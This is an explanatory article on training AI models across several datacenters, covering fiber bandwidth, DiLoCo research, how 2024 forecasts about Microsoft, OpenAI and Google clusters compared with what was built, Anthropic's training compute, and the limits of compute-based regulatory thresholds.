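3.2 petabits / 1 petabit per second = 3.2 seconds

A slower link of 300 terabits per second would take about 11 seconds. If a step lasts 20 seconds and all calculation stops while the sites exchange weights, exchanging them after every step adds about 55% to the training time, compared with less than 3% if they do it every 20 steps.

These speeds are possible because a single pair of fibers can carry far more than a datacenter normally sends through it. Ordinary datacenter transceivers vary only the brightness of the light, using four levels, so each pulse carries 2 bits. Long-distance equipment also varies the timing (phase) of the light wave and sends separate signals in two polarizations, which gives 8 bits per pulse in a common version. It then combines many wavelengths on the same fiber. With 64 wavelengths at 400 gigabits per second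 each, a pair carries 25.6 terabits per second. The article's higher example, 152 wavelengths at 800 gigabits, gives 121.6 terabits. A link of 5 petabits per second would need 196 pairs at the lower rate or 42 at the higher one.

Transceivers for distances up to a few hundred kilometres plug straight into an ordinary network switch. Longer routes need an amplifier every 60 to 100 kilometres, and routes of thousands of kilometres may also need stations that clean up the signal and resend it.

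In the article's example, bandwidth is a bigger problem than latency, because sending the weights takes at least 0.64 seconds, while light takes only 0.043 seconds to make a coast-to-coast round trip. But Patel and his colleagues expected latency to be the limit in the long run, because companies can buy more bandwidth but can't make light travel faster through glass. Most of the cost of a fiber route is permits and digging, so 1,000 pairs cost only slightly more than 200.

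### A 10-gigawatt run on paper

Epoch AI studied a much larger case and was more optimistic about synchronous training. It imagined datacenters beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern half of the US, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fiber. Together they would have 10 GW of power and about 3.7 million GPUs, enough for a 5e28 FLOP training run in 100 days. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text).

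Epoch estimated that batches larger than 1.1 billion tokens would not be worthwhile. At that size, the run would take about 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each. To slow training by no more than 5%, the sites would have to finish each exchange within about 250 milliseconds. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and with links of 6 petabits per second, the whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds.

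Epoch estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters. Burying the fiber would cost about $53,000 per kilometre, while the material for 120 pairs would cost $6,700. This supports the September article's point about digging.

This result depends heavily on the number of bytes sent per parameter and on the batch size. The 220 milliseconds imply that the sites send 2 bytes per parameter. With the article's 4 bytes, the exchange would take about 410 milliseconds and miss the target, although faster links could fix that. Epoch extrapolated its batch size from much smaller runs, and the largest batch that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model was 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the run would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and the exchange would take almost as long as the calculation. Even with unlimited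 bandwidth, the 24-millisecond signal delay would add 9% to every step. Latency would then be a lasting limit, as Patel and colleagues expected, unless the sites synchronized less often.

Epoch AI concluded that a run on this scale was technically feasible but that companies would probably build multi-gigawatt campuses first. A single campus has fewer links that can fail, needs simpler software, and lets a company adopt new training methods that need more communication. Epoch expected companies to spread out when they could not get enough power in one place, and to prefer several sites for anything above 10 GW.

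### DiLoCo

The best evidence on how rarely sites can synchronize comes from a line of research called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. In the basic method, each site starts from the same parameters, *θ*, and trains alone for *H* steps on its own data. The sites then average their changes and apply the average to the starting point. Leaving out a momentum term, which carries over part of earlier updates, the rule for *M* sites is:

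average change = [(*θ*₁ − *θ*) + (*θ*₂ − *θ*) + … + (*θ*ₘ − *θ*)] / *M*

new *θ* = *θ* + *η* × average change

With a step size *η* of 1, this is the plain average of the sites' models, but the momentum version trains a much better model. The sites communicate once every *H* steps, which cuts total traffic by a factor of *H*. But *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that a larger *H* worsens the combined model because the copies move further apart.

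The basic method still sends everything in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. But the sites still have to stay synchronized, so a failure at one can stop the rest.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement and brought back the parameter server. Their system runs on Pathways, which Google had designed with asynchronous operation in mind but, according to the September article, was then using only for synchronous training. Each site trains without waiting for the others and continues if another site fails. A central program on ordinary processors collects one of 24 fragments at each step. It needs only a minimum number of sites to respond, and it gives more weight to those that have processed more data.

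One of their experiments tested the weakness that Patel and colleagues had acknowledged. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model at eight sites with two generations of chips, which ran at different speeds. When the central program waited for all eight sites at each exchange, the model averaged 54.4 on text tests and 37.6 on image tests, but the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. With simple asynchronous training, in which the program waited for just one site, the chips were never idle, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding a short wait while the chips were busy anyway brought the scores back to 55.3 and 37.0, still with no idle time.

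They also trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and simulated the failures of a cluster with 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average. The comparison was with synchronous training that can continue on fewer chips after a failure:

| | Synchronous | Decoupled DiLoCo, eight sites |
|---|---|---|
| Goodput with failures | 58% | 88% |
| Text score, no failures | 70.1 | 69.8 |
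| Text score with failures | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Image score, no failures | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Image score with failures | 59.4 | 58.6 |

The differences in quality are small and go in both directions. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with a goodput of 27% for conventional training, but the 27% is for a system that cannot continue on fewer chips, so the 58% is the fairer comparison.

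The savings in communication are much larger. In a simulation with eight datacenters, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Douillard also reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed.

The same schedule would spread the 400 terabytes in the September article's example over 24 steps. With 20-second steps, that comes to 6.7 terabits per second in each direction, about a quarter of what one fiber pair can carry. Whether a model of that size would train well this way is unknown. The 12-billion-parameter model has about 1/150 as many parameters as SemiAnalysis estimates for GPT-4. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 5-billion-parameter run used about 3e22 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of GPT-4's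 training compute. Douillard and colleagues found that their method compares better with synchronous training as models grow, but they tested that trend only up to 9 billion parameters.

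## 2024 to 2026: the companies' plans, what was built, and the size of training runs

In the September 2024 article, Patel and colleagues also predicted which companies would train across campuses first, and where. Patel added dates and chip counts in an interview a month later. Most of these forecasts were for dates that have now passed.

### The forecasts

Google started ahead, with its large AI datacenters close together in two regions. Three of its sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth is about 50 miles away in Lincoln. Patel and colleagues expected these four to reach about 1 GW together by 2026, and three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, to reach the same total by the end of 2025. Google could then connect the two regions and train one model on several gigawatts. They also estimated that Google needed about 15% more power than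 its chips used, for cooling, fans and other overhead, while Microsoft needed 45% or more because its largest cluster still relied on air cooling.

Even so, they predicted that Microsoft and OpenAI would be the first to build a multi-gigawatt system. Microsoft's planned campus in Wisconsin would be larger than all of Google's Ohio sites combined, and the two companies meant to connect several such campuses across the country for training runs.

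In October 2024 Dylan Patel discussed these plans with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who is no relation. He said that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies such as Lumen and Zayo. From these deals and digging permits, he inferred that Microsoft was connecting five regions. When asked why he thought Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across sites, he cited "their actions." The fiber deals were good evidence that the companies wanted to train this way but much weaker evidence that they could, and he had no figure for how much efficiency they would lose by spreading out.

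Patel expected the largest cluster of 2025 to have 300,000 to 500,000 GPUs, possibly spread over several sites. Each GPU would be two to three times as fast as an H100, making the cluster equivalent to about a million H100s. For 2026 he forecast a single Microsoft site using 1 GW, with 2 to 3 GW across all the linked locations.

Patel's boldest figure was 1e30 FLOP by 2028 or 2029, about 46,500 times SemiAnalysis' estimate for GPT-4. This total included pre-training, later stages of training, the generation of synthetic training data, and some of the computing the model does while working on answers. He did not expect pre-training alone to reach 1e30.

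By a rough calculation, reaching 1e30 FLOP would take 37 GW for a year, or about 12 GW with chips three times as efficient. Patel's rule of thumb is that 1 GW powers about 500,000 GB200s. If each does the work of 2.5 H100s, the method behind the June article's 6e26 FLOP figure gives 7.5e27 FLOP per GW in 100 days, or 2.7e28 in a year. A lab would have to devote roughly its entire capacity to one model and its data, so the forecast describes a lab's total capacity more than any single training run.

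### What the companies built

Datacenters and cables are much easier to confirm than training runs, so the table lists them separately.

| Forecast | Sites and links | Training of one model across sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google: about 1 GW in Ohio by the end of 2025 and 1 GW in Iowa and Nebraska by 2026 | Power was still Google's main bottleneck in November 2025 | Gemini 2.5, in several datacenters that Google did not name |
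| Microsoft and OpenAI first to a multi-gigawatt system | OpenAI had about 2 GW at the start of 2026, from several suppliers; Microsoft had paused over 3.5 GW | GPT-4.5, from a time when OpenAI had about 600 MW or less in total |
| Over $10 billion in fiber deals and five linked regions | Microsoft linked Atlanta with Wisconsin and with older clusters | Microsoft's announcements name no such run |
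| 300,000–500,000 GPUs in one multi-site cluster in 2025 | At most about 280,000 in Atlanta and Arizona | Microsoft's announcements name no such run |
| A 1 GW Microsoft site in 2026 | Oracle's Texas site was due to pass 1 GW in mid-2026, a year before Microsoft could complete its Wisconsin expansion; Epoch AI found that the largest single site doubled every seven months | Not needed |
| 1e30 FLOP for one model by 2028–29 | Not yet due | Most Claude models released in 2026 took under 1e26 |

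The forecast for Microsoft went wrong almost at once. Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) reported in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* that Microsoft had paused more than 3.5 GW of capacity it would otherwise have built by 2028. It had stopped signing new datacenter leases after the second quarter of 2024, so the slowdown had already begun when the September article came out.

Microsoft also lost the $100 billion contract for OpenAI's Stargate cluster. SemiAnalysis believed Microsoft had planned to put it in Wisconsin, but OpenAI chose Oracle and a site in Abilene, Texas. Oracle broke ground there in May 2024 and had the first machines working by September 2025. The first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site was still not running in November 2025, more than two years after construction began. Ontiveros and colleagues blamed slow execution, but they also thought Microsoft had partly chosen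 to step back. Within a few years, OpenAI would have brought in nearly half the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, at lower returns than Azure's other customers.

Microsoft later built the kind of system that the September article had described. Each of the new sites, which Microsoft calls Fairwater, has a GPU building of about 300 MW with room for more than 150,000 GB200s. The Atlanta site started up in October 2025, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* presents it as part of an "AI superfactory", in which sites in different states train models together over a dedicated fiber network. SemiAnalysis put the network's planned speed at over 300 terabits per second, with room to grow beyond 10 petabits per second. At 10 petabits per second, the 400-terabyte exchange in the September article's example would take a third of a second.

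Microsoft's *Infinite scale* reports more than 120,000 new fiber miles in a year. Fiber miles count every strand separately, so a cable with 240 strands, enough for the 120 pairs in Epoch AI's cost estimate, would account for 120,000 fiber miles in 500 miles of trench.

None of this proves that Microsoft or OpenAI has trained a model across the two sites. If SemiAnalysis was right about Wisconsin, the link announced in November 2025 connected to a campus that was not yet running. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said in the announcement that companies would need to train across several regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Microsoft says the network lets it move different kinds of work between sites. Some of that work, such as generating artificial data, needs little coordination, so a company could use all its linked campuses fully while still pre-training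 each model at a single site.

The GPU count for 2025 came closer to the forecast. SemiAnalysis estimated that Microsoft had about 130,000 GPUs for OpenAI in Arizona. If the first Atlanta building was full by the end of the year, the two sites together had about 280,000, just below Patel's range. This total counts chips that Microsoft's network could connect, whether or not they worked on the same model.

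Meanwhile, single sites kept growing, doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. This was much slower than the tenfold annual growth Patel had outlined for multi-site clusters in October 2024, but it gave companies a simpler way to train larger models.

### Models trained at more than one site

Google has the clearest record of training across several datacenters, with Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5. Its report on Gemini 2.5 does not give the datacenters' locations or power, so that run confirms the method that Patel and colleagues described, but not the gigawatt scale they forecast. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reported that Google had trained Gemini 3 entirely on its own TPUs, which does not show how many sites it used.

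Google's capacity is also a poor guide to the size of its own training runs, because Google sells so much of that capacity. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) write in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that more than 20% of the TPUs shipped between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Google's competitor Anthropic, in addition to those Anthropic rents.

GPT-4.5 is OpenAI's best example of training across several datacenters. When the company released it in February 2025, its researchers said they had pre-trained it at multiple datacenters at the same time. The central claim of the September article, that OpenAI would train a single model at more than one site, therefore came true within six months. OpenAI did not say how far apart the datacenters were or how often they exchanged results. The run cannot have used anywhere near a gigawatt, because by Patel's figures OpenAI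 had only about 600 MW in total at the start of 2025.

SemiAnalysis later played down OpenAI's pre-training. In November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, so the statement holds only because of the words "successful" and "broadly deployed". Both qualifications have some basis. OpenAI first offered GPT-4.5 only to developers and to subscribers paying $200 a month, and withdrew it from developers in July 2025 because newer models did similar work at a much lower price. But we can infer little from this commercial failure about whether the multi-site training worked, and OpenAI did finish the run and release the model.

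By August 2026, Kan and colleagues were reporting that OpenAI had overcome its pre-training problems and was working on a much larger model, code-named "Doug". They gave no figure for its training compute and did not say where OpenAI would train it.

### Chips become the main limit

The case for training across several campuses was that no single place had enough power. By March 2026, Patel thought the main limit on AI computing was moving from power and datacenters back to chips (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). A company can build a datacenter in less than a year, while a chip factory takes two or three years. Chipmakers had also moved most of the production they could spare from phones and PCs to AI.

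By 2028 or 2029 he expected the tightest limit to be the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Making enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips to use 1 GW takes about 3.5 of these machines a year. Patel expected about 700 to exist by 2030. If they made nothing but AI chips, that would be enough for

700 / 3.5 = 200 GW of new chips a year

Patel saw many ways around the shortage of large gas turbines, including ship engines, fuel cells and batteries, though he did not think power would be easy to find. Companies could afford these alternatives because doubling the price of electricity would raise the hourly cost of an H100 only from about $1.40 to $1.50.

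This weakens the September 2024 argument but doesn't refute it. The supply of chips limits the total computing available to all companies, but a company splits a cluster when one site can't get enough power or land. Microsoft gave that reason for building its second Fairwater site so far from the first. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis still called power Google's main bottleneck, though it blamed this partly on Google's contracts with new datacenter suppliers, which could take three years to negotiate.

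### How much computing one model gets

Patel's next interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (August 2026), suggested a different reason why companies had little need for giant multi-site runs. He said Anthropic used less than 200 MW for about two months to pre-train Mythos, one of its most capable models. That was no more than about a tenth of Anthropic's total capacity, which he had put at 2 to 2.5 GW in March, and the run would have fit in a single Fairwater building.

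Dylan Patel said a lab might not be able to use all its gigawatts on one model because its chips are in different places, clusters are hard to coordinate, and multi-site training is difficult. He also said that in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from scores, generating more attempts does not always improve the model. He thought reinforcement learning had used even less power at any one site than pre-training. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that it had used more computing in total, but Dylan Patel did not give a figure.

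Patel estimates that a typical leading lab uses about 50% of its computing for research, such as testing new model designs and mixtures of data, and 40% for inference, which means running finished models for users. Only 10% goes to development, the training runs that produce the models the lab releases. He expected the share for research and training to grow as AI systems took over more of the research. The split fits his figures for Mythos, but those are not independent evidence because they also come from him.

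The power figure gives a rough upper limit on the size of the run. Scaling the June article's 8-bit figure of 6e26 FLOP from 150 MW and 100 days to 200 MW and 60 days gives

6e26 × (200 / 150) × (60 / 100) = 4.8e26 FLOP

With 16-bit arithmetic, the result is 2.7e26. With GB200s, which use 2 kilowatts each and are up to three times as fast as an H100, the result could be as high as 1.1e27. Anthropic also trains on Google's and Amazon's chips, which could raise or lower these numbers.

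Anthropic's own figures are lower. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning. A total of 1e26 FLOP is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4. The 100,000 H100s described in the June article could do that much computation in 17 days with 8-bit arithmetic, or 29 days with 16-bit.

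Kaplan said only "most", so the statement is consistent with Mythos having used more than 1e26, as Vladimir Nesov noted on LessWrong in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Even with H100s and 16-bit arithmetic, the least productive case in the power estimate above, a two-month run would stay under 1e26 only if it averaged less than about 74 MW. If Patel's figure is close to what Anthropic used, Mythos was probably an exception.

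Anthropic's capacity grew much faster than most of its training runs. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, which is about a 90-fold increase in the annual rate. Kaplan attributes most of the recent improvement in models to better algorithms, though he considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This fits Patel's split, in which research gets five times as much computing as the final training runs.

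### Thresholds and monitoring

Small training runs are a problem for laws that cover models based on the computing used to train them. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 1e26 FLOP, which most of the 2026 Claude models would not reach. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's warning that this threshold can miss capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 1e25 for large developers, which is less than half the estimate for GPT-4. Proposals to monitor large datacenters face a similar problem, as backslashN pointed out. At the June article's 8-bit speed, about 17,000 H100s could do 1e26 FLOP in 100 days with only 25 MW, and training methods that need little communication could spread that work across several sites. Patel estimated in August 2026 that most leading Chinese labs had 100 to 200 MW each, and he said in 2024 that China could easily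 hide a gigawatt among its factories. But a final training run is only a small part of the work. If a lab needs five times as much computing for research, rules based on a company's total computing would cover developers that a limit on single runs misses. They would still miss a smaller group that copied the finished methods. Such rules would need better data on how labs use their chips, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its own.
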